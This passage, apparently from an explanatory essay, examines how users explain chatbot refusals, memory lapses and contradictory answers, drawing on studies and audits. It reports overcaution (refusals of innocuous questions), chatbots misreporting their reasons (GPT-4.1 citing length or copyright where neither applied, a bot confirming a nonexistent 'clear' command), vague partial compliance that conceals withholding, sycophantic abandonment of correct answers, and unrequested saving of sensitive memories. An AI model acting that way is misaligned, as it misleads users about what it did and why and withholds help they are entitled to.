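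The interviews illustrate such theories, but six users are too few to show how common the theories are. Only 13 of the 32 users in the survey had met a refusal while seeking support. When users and professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, close to the midpoint of 4. These ratings are milder than the interviews suggest, and most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Both groups rated the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term ones. One man, who had felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT stopped discussing something with him, later thought it had been right to tell him to seek help.

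Several users wanted chatbots to attribute refusals to the system's limits instead of blaming the user. The woman who had felt shame preferred the wording of Replika, a companion chatbot, which apologised that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording is kinder, but if a rule caused the refusal, it gives users a false theory and may lead them to expect that the chatbot will be able to discuss the topic later.

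### Refusals compared with wrong answers

People who complain about refusals usually compare them with a good answer, but the alternative may be a false one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested refusals, good answers and false answers together. In February 2026 they recruited 600 American adults, 599 of whom passed an attention check, and told them that they would be judging the accuracy of AI-generated content. Each person read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and watched a reply to each appear as though someone were typing it. The researchers had prepared every reply beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had made some false on purpose. One false reply stated that American lawyers may sometimes bend the truth to protect their clients.

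They divided the participants among five conditions that varied how many refusals people received and whether the chatbot gave a reason. An unexplained refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question". An explained one added that the system had found too little relevant information, or that the information conflicted. All the refusals were abstentions, and none suggested that a rule prevented the chatbot from answering. After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

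| Condition | People | Correct, false and refused replies | Satisfaction with correct replies | With false replies | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 121 | 9, 9, 0 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Few, unexplained | 120 | 8, 8, 2 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Few, explained | 120 | 8, 8, 2 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Many, unexplained | 120 | 7, 7, 4 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Many, explained | 118 | 7, 7, 4 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

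Participants liked false answers much better than refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they gave correct answers about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. The rating for false answers is near the middle of the scale, so many participants probably half believed them and preferred them to no answer at all.

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When four of the 18 replies were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even when refusals were rare and came with a reason, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was slightly lower than in the condition without refusals (3.21 against 3.38).

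At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ across the five conditions, so people could dislike each refusal without thinking less of the system. However, people with a strong need for cognitive closure (a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

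In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The researchers had wondered whether an occasional refusal would make a system look careful and so increase trust in the answers it did give. They conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of discernment.

The participants were right not to credit the refusing system with better answers. Exactly half the answers were false in every condition, so the refusals had not made the remaining answers more accurate. A fairer test would use a system that declined mainly when it was about to be wrong, and would give people time to notice this.

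These ratings matter beyond the experiment because providers train models on people's preferences between replies. If raters mark down every "I don't know", training on their ratings will push a model to guess. Some users may be annoyed by refusals and others by invented answers, and satisfying the first group can make things worse for the second.

### The style of a refusal and the user's intent

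The refusals in that experiment were about missing knowledge. For safety refusals, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that people cared far more about how the chatbot refused than about whether the user deserved to be refused.

The researchers gave 480 people eight questions each and supplied a motive for every question. Someone who asked how to make fire without matches might be a camper learning survival skills, or might be planning to burn evidence of a crime. For half the participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with harmless motives and held back on the harmful ones. The other half got the reverse. Holding back took one of four forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, or a reply in general terms, which the researchers call partial compliance.

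The table gives the average change in ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

| Style | How helpful | How ethically appropriate | How frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Zheng and colleagues compared how much the style of a response and the user's motive influenced people's ratings. Style accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (eta squared = 0.219), and motive accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004). Participants were asked to judge the ethics of the reply in light of the motive, but the motive made almost no difference to their average rating.

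This finding may not apply to refusals in general. Participants were playing a part, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in it. The questions were also innocuous on their face. One was how vaccines work, and refusing to answer it seems absurd even if the person asking plans to write an anti-vaccine speech. A request for a working bomb design might have produced a different result.

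The tiny figure for motive is also an average, and motive mattered mostly by changing how much a given style annoyed people. When the researchers let the effect of each style vary with motive, partial compliance lowered helpfulness by 0.76 points for people with a harmless motive and by 2.08 for people with a harmful one.

Explanations helped here, as they had in earlier work. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less appropriate than informative ones.

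Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which did best on every measure. But they define it as a reply that appears cooperative, is deliberately vague and never mentions that the chatbot is withholding anything. A user who gets such a reply doesn't know that the chatbot refused, so he can't form a correct theory of why. He may decide that the chatbot is stupid, or that the company has secretly weakened it.

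People's preferences about refusals seem to change with experience. A woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said that gentle redirections suited newcomers, but that regular users came to see them as camouflage. She preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell from them that something she had written had triggered a rule. Participants who judge eight single replies in 15 minutes can't gain that experience, so their ratings probably overstate how much regular users would like vague replies.

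### Political refusals by Chinese models

The best evidence for the theory that a refusal is censorship comes from models from China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, some in 2023 and the others in 2025. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, so chance could not explain much of their results.

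When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers from the Chinese models were worse than refusals, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu then considered two explanations other than deliberate censorship by the companies. Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from Chinese text that decades of censorship had left incomplete. If so, they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese companies might also have had fewer resources or different customers. That should have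 affected all the questions alike, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 could also produce this pattern. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one that predated the regulations, but Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain its lower rate.

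They caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals, because it is observational and compares different models instead of following the same ones over time. They also detected refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not know", which would count honest abstentions too. But this would apply to every model, and ignorance alone doesn't easily explain why the refusals are so concentrated in the subjects that the government suppresses.

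A user who got one of these refusals would see little of this evidence. In a typical reply, ChatGLM apologised and said that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information, without mentioning the government. DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong, but a tourist would be more likely to think the product was broken.

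### When censorship and copyright are the wrong explanation

In August 2025, GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Wikipedia page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China". Its reply described the passage as long and sensitive, and repeating it as impractical. Someone who had read about DeepSeek's censorship could easily conclude that an American product was censored in the same way.

A comparison by Dai and colleagues gives little support to that theory. Throughout the summer, they asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that China censors, but under 3% of all pages. GPT-4.1 refused the two groups at similar rates, 4.9% and 3.9%.

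Length, the reason GPT-4.1 gave, doesn't fully explain the refusal either. The page was longer than about 97% of the pages in the collection, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer ones in more than 380 instances. It cited length in about 70% of all its refusals, and sometimes cited it again after the researchers had shortened the text.

Copyright refusals raise the same difficulty, because a chatbot can cite copyright even when copying is allowed. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat some Wikipedia pages "due to its length and copyright policies", although Wikipedia's licences expressly allow anyone to copy its text with attribution. Suppose a chatbot also cites copyright when someone asks it to copy out a chapter from a photograph of a Victorian novel that has long been in the public domain. The obvious theory is that the company runs a copyright filter with an out-of-date list of books, but no such list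 could justify the Wikipedia refusals.

A filter could have caused the refusals if it matched the text against books or articles that quote Wikipedia. The model could also have learned in training to decline requests for long verbatim copies and to give copyright as the usual reason. The second explanation seems more likely, because the copyright reason appeared in the model's own prose, often alongside an objection to the length. Dai and colleagues could not confirm a cause from outside the company, and they don't treat any of the stated reasons as an account of what happened inside the model.

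The documented cause of a refusal is sometimes more mundane than users' theories. OpenAI offers programmers a separate moderation check, which reports the category of any problem it finds. The check flagged biographical material about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. A user who saw only that the text was blocked might suspect political bias. Violence was the reason for about 82% of the check's flags, including those on descriptions of television police dramas.

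### What one refusal can tell a user

A refusal shows that the product declined one wording of a request on one occasion. Because replies vary by chance, that refusal is weak evidence of what the product would do the next time.

Repeating a request helps explain a chatbot's refusals more than reading one refusal closely. In September 2025, Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse more pages about abortion, so they sent it several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included for comparison. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. If four people had asked for that page, one could have got it while the other three concluded that the subject was banned.

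How well a single refusal predicts the next response to the same request also depends on the model. Over the summer, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the 3,121 pages in some runs and refused them in others. That is more than the 120 or so pages it refused in an average run, so one refusal was a poor guide to what it would do next time. A refusal from DeepSeek was a good guide, because it was inconsistent on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese.

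A user can copy the researchers' method on a small scale by sending the same prompt in several new conversations. Six refusals in a row would be fairly good evidence of a firm tendency, since a chatbot that refused 60% of the time would refuse six times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Making a similar request on a neutral subject helps to show whether the chatbot is following a rule about the topic or lacks the ability. For example, if it won't transcribe a page from any book, even one out of copyright, then copyright is probably not the reason.

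Even when a chatbot refuses consistently, users can't tell who decided on the refusal or why. GPT-5's refusals rose from 0% to 20% of the abortion pages in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills sent by post. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of a connection but say they can only speculate. The rise also involved only two pages. Users who notice a refusal soon after a news story have even less evidence, because they usually have no record of what the chatbot did before.

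One refusal also can't show that a provider has singled somebody out. The man who mentioned his drinking would have needed to know whether other people got the same reply to the same remark. The nursery-school teacher can rule out a complete ban on the subject of foxgloves, because her reworded question got an answer. But she doesn't know whether the new wording made the difference. To find out, she would have to try the old wording again in a new conversation.

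## Theories of why a chatbot forgets

The nursery-school teacher also thought her chatbot had forgotten her instruction to keep every answer under a hundred words. Thirty messages after she gave it, the chatbot wrote six hundred words. But people use "forgot" for several events, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

| What happened | What the user notices | What may help |
|---|---|---|
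| Early text dropped out of the context window | The chatbot ignores something from the start of a very long chat | Repeating it |
| The product summarised the early messages | The chatbot keeps the gist but loses details | Restating the details |
| The text is still in the window but has little effect on the answer | The chatbot ignores an instruction, even in a fairly short chat | Repeating it next to the question |
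| The user opened a new chat and no saved memory carried over | The chatbot knows nothing of yesterday's conversation | Returning to the old chat or pasting from it |
| The product never saved a note | The chatbot recalls some facts about the user but not this one | Asking it to remember the fact |
| The product saved a note but didn't retrieve it | The fact appears in the memory settings but not in the answer | Mentioning the fact in the question |
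| The note went out of date, or the product replaced it | Answers fit an earlier stage of the user's life | Correcting the note |
| Another model took over | The chatbot's habits change partway through a chat | Checking the model's name |

Repeating an instruction helps in several of these cases, so a user who gets a better answer that way learns little about what went wrong. Asking the chatbot to quote the instruction word for word is more informative. If it gives the exact words, the text was available and the chatbot failed to act on it. If it can't, the text may no longer be available, or the chatbot may have failed to find it.

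### An 8,000-token conversation

Suppose a product has a context window of only 8,000 tokens, and each turn, meaning one question and its answer, takes up 400. The window holds 20 turns. If the teacher gives her hundred-word rule in turn 1, the model receives it through turn 20. Turn 21 would bring the total to 8,400 tokens, so the product drops turn 1, including the rule, although the teacher can still see it on her screen.

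In practice the rule would drop out sooner, because the system prompt and saved memories share the same space. If they take 2,000 tokens, 6,000 remain, enough for 15 turns. Pasting in a 2,000-token document reduces that to ten.

The teacher may not notice the loss at first. At turn 21 the window still contains 19 short answers, and a model that continues the text it is given may well keep writing short ones. The last of those answers drops out at turn 40. If the chatbot writes six hundred words at turn 33, she has no reason to connect this with turn 21. If she repeats the rule in turn 34, it stays in the window through turn 53, so the theory that a chatbot needs reminding now and then is correct for this product.

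The product could also summarise old turns instead of dropping them. Condensing the first ten turns from 4,000 tokens to 400 would make room for nine more of average length. The rule would remain only if the summary included it.

### Windows in current products

Most current windows are far larger. Anthropic lists 1 million tokens for most of the recent models in its Cowork product and 200,000 for some older ones. At 400 tokens a turn, the larger window holds 2,500 turns and the smaller holds 500. A conversation of 300,000 tokens fits only in the larger window, so switching models can be enough to push early messages out. The size also depends on the product. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the larger window for two models that are listed at only 200,000 tokens in Cowork.

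Some products can hold much less text. Danisan's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, gives second-hand figures of 16,000 tokens for the free version of ChatGPT and about 3,000 for the free version of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. If the second figure is right, a Character.AI user could lose the start of a conversation after seven turns of 400 tokens each.

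When a conversation nears the limit, many products use compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this the primary strategy for long conversations. Claude does it automatically for people on paid plans who have switched on code execution, which lets most of their conversations continue indefinitely. Compaction can start well before the window is full. In Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of 1 million tokens but compacts at 500,000. Anthropic quoted one customer, a programmer, on what followed compaction: "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles."

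Even with a large window, a model may not use everything in it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on a test of retrieving information from very long texts, which Anthropic reported as the best result of any leading model at that length. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which chatbots performed worse as conversations grew, even though the product supplied the whole history. Researchers call this problem "lost in the middle". It could explain why the chatbot ignored the teacher's hundred-word rule.

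### Notes between conversations

ChatGPT's memory has changed twice since it was introduced, so a theory that was right one year could be wrong the next. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI compares the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that combines information from many conversations into a summary and keeps it updated, working mainly in the background.

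Each design can fail differently. The early notes became outdated, so a person who had asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore might get Singapore restaurants after flying home. The newer system is meant to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But because it keeps revising its memories, a detail it used last month may be gone. OpenAI therefore recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

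Even a detail that ChatGPT has kept may not reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product searches a user's history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. A parent who once mentioned a child's nut allergy is safer mentioning it again when asking for a recipe.

### Four theories of memory

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. They found four theories, though they don't report how many people held each.

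Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This describes the context window well, and it was true of ChatGPT as a whole until OpenAI added saved memories. People who hold this theory can open a new chat when a chatbot keeps following a bad instruction. One participant complained that ChatGPT kept changing his code to fit his first requirement, and he solved this by starting "a completely new environment". A new chat removes the old messages from the context window, but if the product has saved the unwanted requirement as a note, that note can still affect the new chat.

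Others thought that ChatGPT remembers by training on their conversations. One asked whether it relabelled old chats and put them back into the model. ChatGPT can recall details from saved notes without any training. Chats can still end up in training, because OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. People who held this theory worried that private information would become a permanent part of the model and reach strangers.

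A third group, often people with some technical experience, described memory as an active process. One thought ChatGPT added the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is roughly how a context window works. Another thought it picked out important points and stored them separately, which is roughly how saved memory works. The active theory can make people uneasy, because a system that selects and summarises might infer things about them that they never stated. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could lead people to censor themselves.

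The remaining participants said they didn't know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and an AI researcher said he had never used it. Another had turned memory on but had never opened the page for managing it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the buffer theory encourages people to overshare, because they expect the chatbot to forget everything when the conversation ends. This is plausible, but the interviews don't demonstrate it. Someone can believe that a chatbot forgets and still distrust the company that runs it, and one of the two people quoted as holding the theory reported leaving out significant personal data.

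### What programmers expected a chatbot to remember

In chat logs, people make the opposite mistake and expect a chatbot to remember more than it can. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot, a free service, had no memory of earlier conversations, no web access and no way to run code. The researchers used language models to pick out conversations in which the user seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked, then checked 754 of these by hand. They found at least one of eight possible misconceptions in 450.

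That is 60% of the conversations they checked, but only about 4% of the full set, because the models had selected the 754 as likely cases. The most common misconception, found in 221 conversations, was about web access. Only eight conversations concerned memory between sessions. In one, the user asked the chatbot to repeat a system message from earlier, and it replied that it retained nothing between interactions.

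A count of only eight doesn't show that people understood the chatbot's memory, because a false belief about memory appears in a log only if the user happens to refer to an earlier conversation. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot forgets everything leaves no trace in the logs. The researchers also left out people who mentioned an earlier chat but pasted in what had been said, since they probably knew the chatbot couldn't recall it.

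The chatbot sometimes confirmed users' mistaken beliefs about what it remembered. One user explained that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked whether they would like to continue it. In five other conversations, the user tried to wipe the chat with a command, usually by typing "clear". No such command existed, but the chatbot never said so. In one case it replied "Understood!", and the user moved on to a new topic. He may have believed this had erased the old messages, but they were still part of the conversation.

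Replies like these can lead people to keep believing a theory. O'Brien and colleagues found that 18% of the internet addresses used to ask the chatbot to read a web page were used to ask this in more than one conversation. None of the 62 addresses used to ask for a picture or other non-text output were used to repeat the request in another conversation. This may be because people notice when a picture is missing but can mistake an invented summary of a web page for a real one. People whose requests failed visibly may also have stopped using the service. There were too few cases about memory to measure how often they recurred.

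### How lapses feel to frequent users

Evidence on how people experience these lapses is limited. For a thesis, Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users in the summer of 2025, eight of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI. Danisan recruited people who could recall a chatbot forgetting something important, so the interviews can't show how often lapses upset people.

Ten of the 12 described feeling annoyed or frustrated. Six reacted more strongly when the chatbot forgot something personal, using words such as "hurt" and "disappointed". One compared it to her sister forgetting her birthday. Another had spent at least 30 hours talking to one character and had come to depend on it. A man who called the chatbot "just a robot" felt slightly disappointed for "maybe a millisecond".

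Most of them tried to restore the conversation. They reminded the chatbot of what they had said, steered the story back, or pinned important messages where the product allowed it. One copied old chats and condensed them into bullet points, doing by hand what compaction does automatically. Another kept repeating his version of events until the chatbot adopted it, and abandoned the character if that failed. Three people said they shared less about themselves after a lapse, while two stayed as open or became more so.

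Danisan recorded what users called forgetting but not its cause, and some of the cases may not have involved memory. A chatbot playing a blonde character from an online series described her as a brunette. The model may never have learned her hair colour, or it may have produced an unlikely word. Another user described a car accident in which he was in car B, but the chatbot kept writing his defence from the point of view of car A, even after he repeated the facts. The facts were probably still in the context window, since he had just repeated them.

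A chatbot's replies can support the theory of a forgetful friend even when the problem wasn't forgetting. One woman said that when she corrected ChatGPT's way of talking, it would answer with something like "silly me. I forgot."

### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

Other users discover that a chatbot has remembered something they never asked it to. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had made 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the preceding message.

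They searched for requests using phrases such as "remember" and "note that". The phrases they list are all in English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search could have missed requests in other languages. A second audit makes this less of a concern. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They found no request behind 95% of the 7,051 entries they examined, which came from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

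ChatGPT's published rules allowed it to save useful details unasked, so these results don't mean that it broke them. But the results fit poorly with OpenAI's later account of a system that depended on strong cues. If the system did depend on them, those cues were rarely instructions to remember.

Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data, such as a name, and 52% as containing psychological detail, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, even though OpenAI's documentation said the chatbot was trained not to save sensitive details unless asked. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries, and its labels for personal data matched human judgements only 74% of the time.

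The second audit's main figure on health is less reliable. Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of entries, but the same model gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which the researchers reserved for text without personal health data. The two figures can't both be right. Much of the 41% consisted of details such as age, gender and occupation. Their examples do show one way notes can mislead, since ChatGPT had turned a question about a current cough into a lasting fact about the user.

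Both audits describe the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque found that by September 2026 ChatGPT was showing a general summary by default instead of separate entries, and that data exports no longer seemed to include the entries. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not cover everything ChatGPT can draw on. Users can still switch back to the older list, but those who keep the new system have less information to check their theories against.

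### From a wrong theory to a privacy risk

Suppose the teacher asks ChatGPT to help her apply for a job at another school. She believes the buffer theory, so she talks freely and then deletes the chat. But ChatGPT has saved a note that she is looking for a new job, and deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the note. A month later, she is writing a newsletter with her head teacher beside her, and ChatGPT offers to mention that she is leaving.

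She would have had to delete the note, the chat and any other copy in her files or connected apps. Other controls do less than their names suggest. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may draw new memories from her past chats. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the subject less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

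A temporary chat would have protected her better, provided she didn't save it afterwards, because it doesn't create or update memories. It might still have used information ChatGPT already had about her unless she selected "Unpersonalized" before starting. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that people must choose a temporary chat before they share anything, but often realise only later that they want the chatbot to forget.

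Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some hadn't thought about storage when they typed, and others had been drunk, distressed or short of sleep. Several deleted the information, or asked the chatbot to forget it, and still didn't know whether it was "truly gone". Even if the chatbot stopped mentioning the subject, they couldn't tell whether it had deleted the information or just hadn't retrieved it. The study recruited only people who had already had this experience, so it doesn't show how common the experience is.

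## Theories of why a chatbot contradicts itself

The chatbot told the nursery-school teacher that cherry laurel was toxic and, the next morning, that it was harmless. Forgetting is a weak explanation, because the first answer was still in the conversation. If a colleague had given her both answers, she might have suspected him of lying or of not knowing. A chatbot can give both answers even if nothing has changed in the meantime, because it chooses its words partly at random.

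### How sampling produces two answers

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, and pᵢ is the probability of choosing that token. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, so the result is positive even when the score is negative. Σⱼ adds these results for all tokens in the vocabulary, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is low and more common when it is high.

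Suppose a question has two possible answers, "yes" with a score of 0.847 and "no" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, exp(0.847) is about 2.33 and exp(0) is 1, so "yes" has a probability of 2.33 ÷ 3.33, or 70%. Two people who ask in new conversations will then get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Five people will all get the same answer only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to about 84% and lowers the chance that two answers differ to about 26%.

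| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Two answers disagree | Five answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 26% | 43% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost never | Almost always |

A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to pick the top-scoring token, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

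A real answer takes many of these draws, and each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. If chance produces "harmless" early in a sentence about laurel, the model continues from that word and may go on to give reasons for it. Models can write such reasons easily, even for wrong answers, so two contradictory answers can sound equally sure. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, obtained explanations for 12 wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each was correct.

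The consequences are greater when the product can act as well as write. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support program, a difference of a few tokens determines whether the program looks up an order or passes the complaint to a human.

### Differences that remain without sampling

If a model always picked the top-scoring token, it should write the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

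The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which shifts each token's score very slightly. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the rest of the text can then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem in systems running at temperature zero.

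Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user who blames heavy traffic for a changed answer could be right, though traffic affects the answer only through rounding. Many of these changes are also harmless. For example, both birthplaces are correct because Queens is part of New York City. The company counted distinct texts, whether or not they contradicted each other.

### Causes other than chance

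Sampling and rounding can change an answer even when the user changes nothing. The other causes leave traces that a user can sometimes check.

| Cause | What points to it |
|---|---|
| Sampling or rounding | Both answers turn up when the user repeats the same question in new conversations |
| Changed wording | Each wording has its own usual answer over several tries |
| Different memories | The difference disappears in conversations that use no saved memory |
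| Different search results | The answers cite different pages, or only one of them used a search |
| Yielding to pushback | The answer changes after the user objects, without new evidence |
| An updated model | The old answer stops appearing after a certain date |

Small changes in wording are easy to overlook. The teacher first asked whether laurel belonged in a leaflet about poisonous plants, which hints at the answer. If she asked the next morning whether a laurel hedge was safe, she may have thought she was repeating the question, but the model received different text.

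A user who doubts a reply may check it by writing "Are you sure?" or "I think that's wrong", and the chatbot may then give up a correct answer. Researchers call this tendency to defer to the user sycophancy. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment from a report by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers obtained correct answers about climate from 15 models and then repeatedly disputed those answers. Every model eventually accepted some of the researchers' false claims.

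If a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, that is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. A better check is to ask the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning the doubt.

### Lying, hiding and other suspicions

People who don't know about sampling may think a chatbot that contradicts itself is lying, has changed its mind, is hiding the real answer, treats people differently or is incompetent. Each of these theories predicts something that sampling does not.

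Lying normally means saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues use "banal" deception for a chatbot's false or misleading output in general, which would cover the wrong laurel answer whether or not there was any intent to deceive. One way to look for ordinary lying is to check whom the errors benefit, since random errors would not consistently favour anyone. If a chatbot kept making mistakes that flattered its maker's products but not rivals', chance would be a poor explanation, although biased training could have the same effect as an intention to deceive.

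A chatbot's reaction to being caught in a mistake is less informative. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, contrasts chatbots, which apologise freely, with pathological liars, who typically deny and escalate. But a chatbot that yields to pushback may also apologise for a correct answer, so an apology doesn't show which answer to believe.

People who think the chatbot has changed its mind will probably trust the later answer. But when the answers differ because of random sampling, their order doesn't show which is right, and the answer "harmless" could as easily have come first. If the model had permanently switched to a new answer, the old one would stop appearing in new conversations. Within one conversation, though, there can be a good reason for a chatbot to revise its answer, such as the user supplying a missing fact.

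The theory that a chatbot is hiding the real answer is easy to confirm by accident. Suppose a user suspects that the true answer is "no", and the chatbot answers "no" 30% of the time. If she asks in five new conversations, she has an 83% chance of getting at least one "no" (1 − 0.7⁵), and she may take it for a slip that reveals the truth. But if the provider were suppressing "no", the chatbot would rarely give that answer to a plain question, let alone 30% of the time.

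Two friends who get different answers can test the theory that the provider treats them differently. One of them can first ask the same question several times from her own account. If she gets both answers, sampling is enough to explain the difference. If each friend keeps getting the same answer as before, the theory gains support, and it gains more if the difference disappears when neither uses saved memory. In that case the product was treating them differently, but probably because of what it had stored about them.

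The incompetence theory is the hardest to separate from sampling because both can be true. A model with little information about laurel may spread its probability over several answers, and sampling from them then produces contradictions. If the right answer comes up in 19 conversations out of 20, the wrong one was probably chance. If the answers are evenly split, the user has good reason to doubt the chatbot on that question, though not necessarily on others.

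### Errors to some users, autonomous acts to others

People's experience affects which explanation they choose. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave unpredictable and meaningless replies, which the researchers call nonsensical hallucinations. They then interviewed the participants. Those with a computer science background or regular experience of language models saw such a reply as an error. Novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord.

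A strange reply also abruptly changed how people saw ChatGPT. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now it seemed like either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Some participants found this unsettling.

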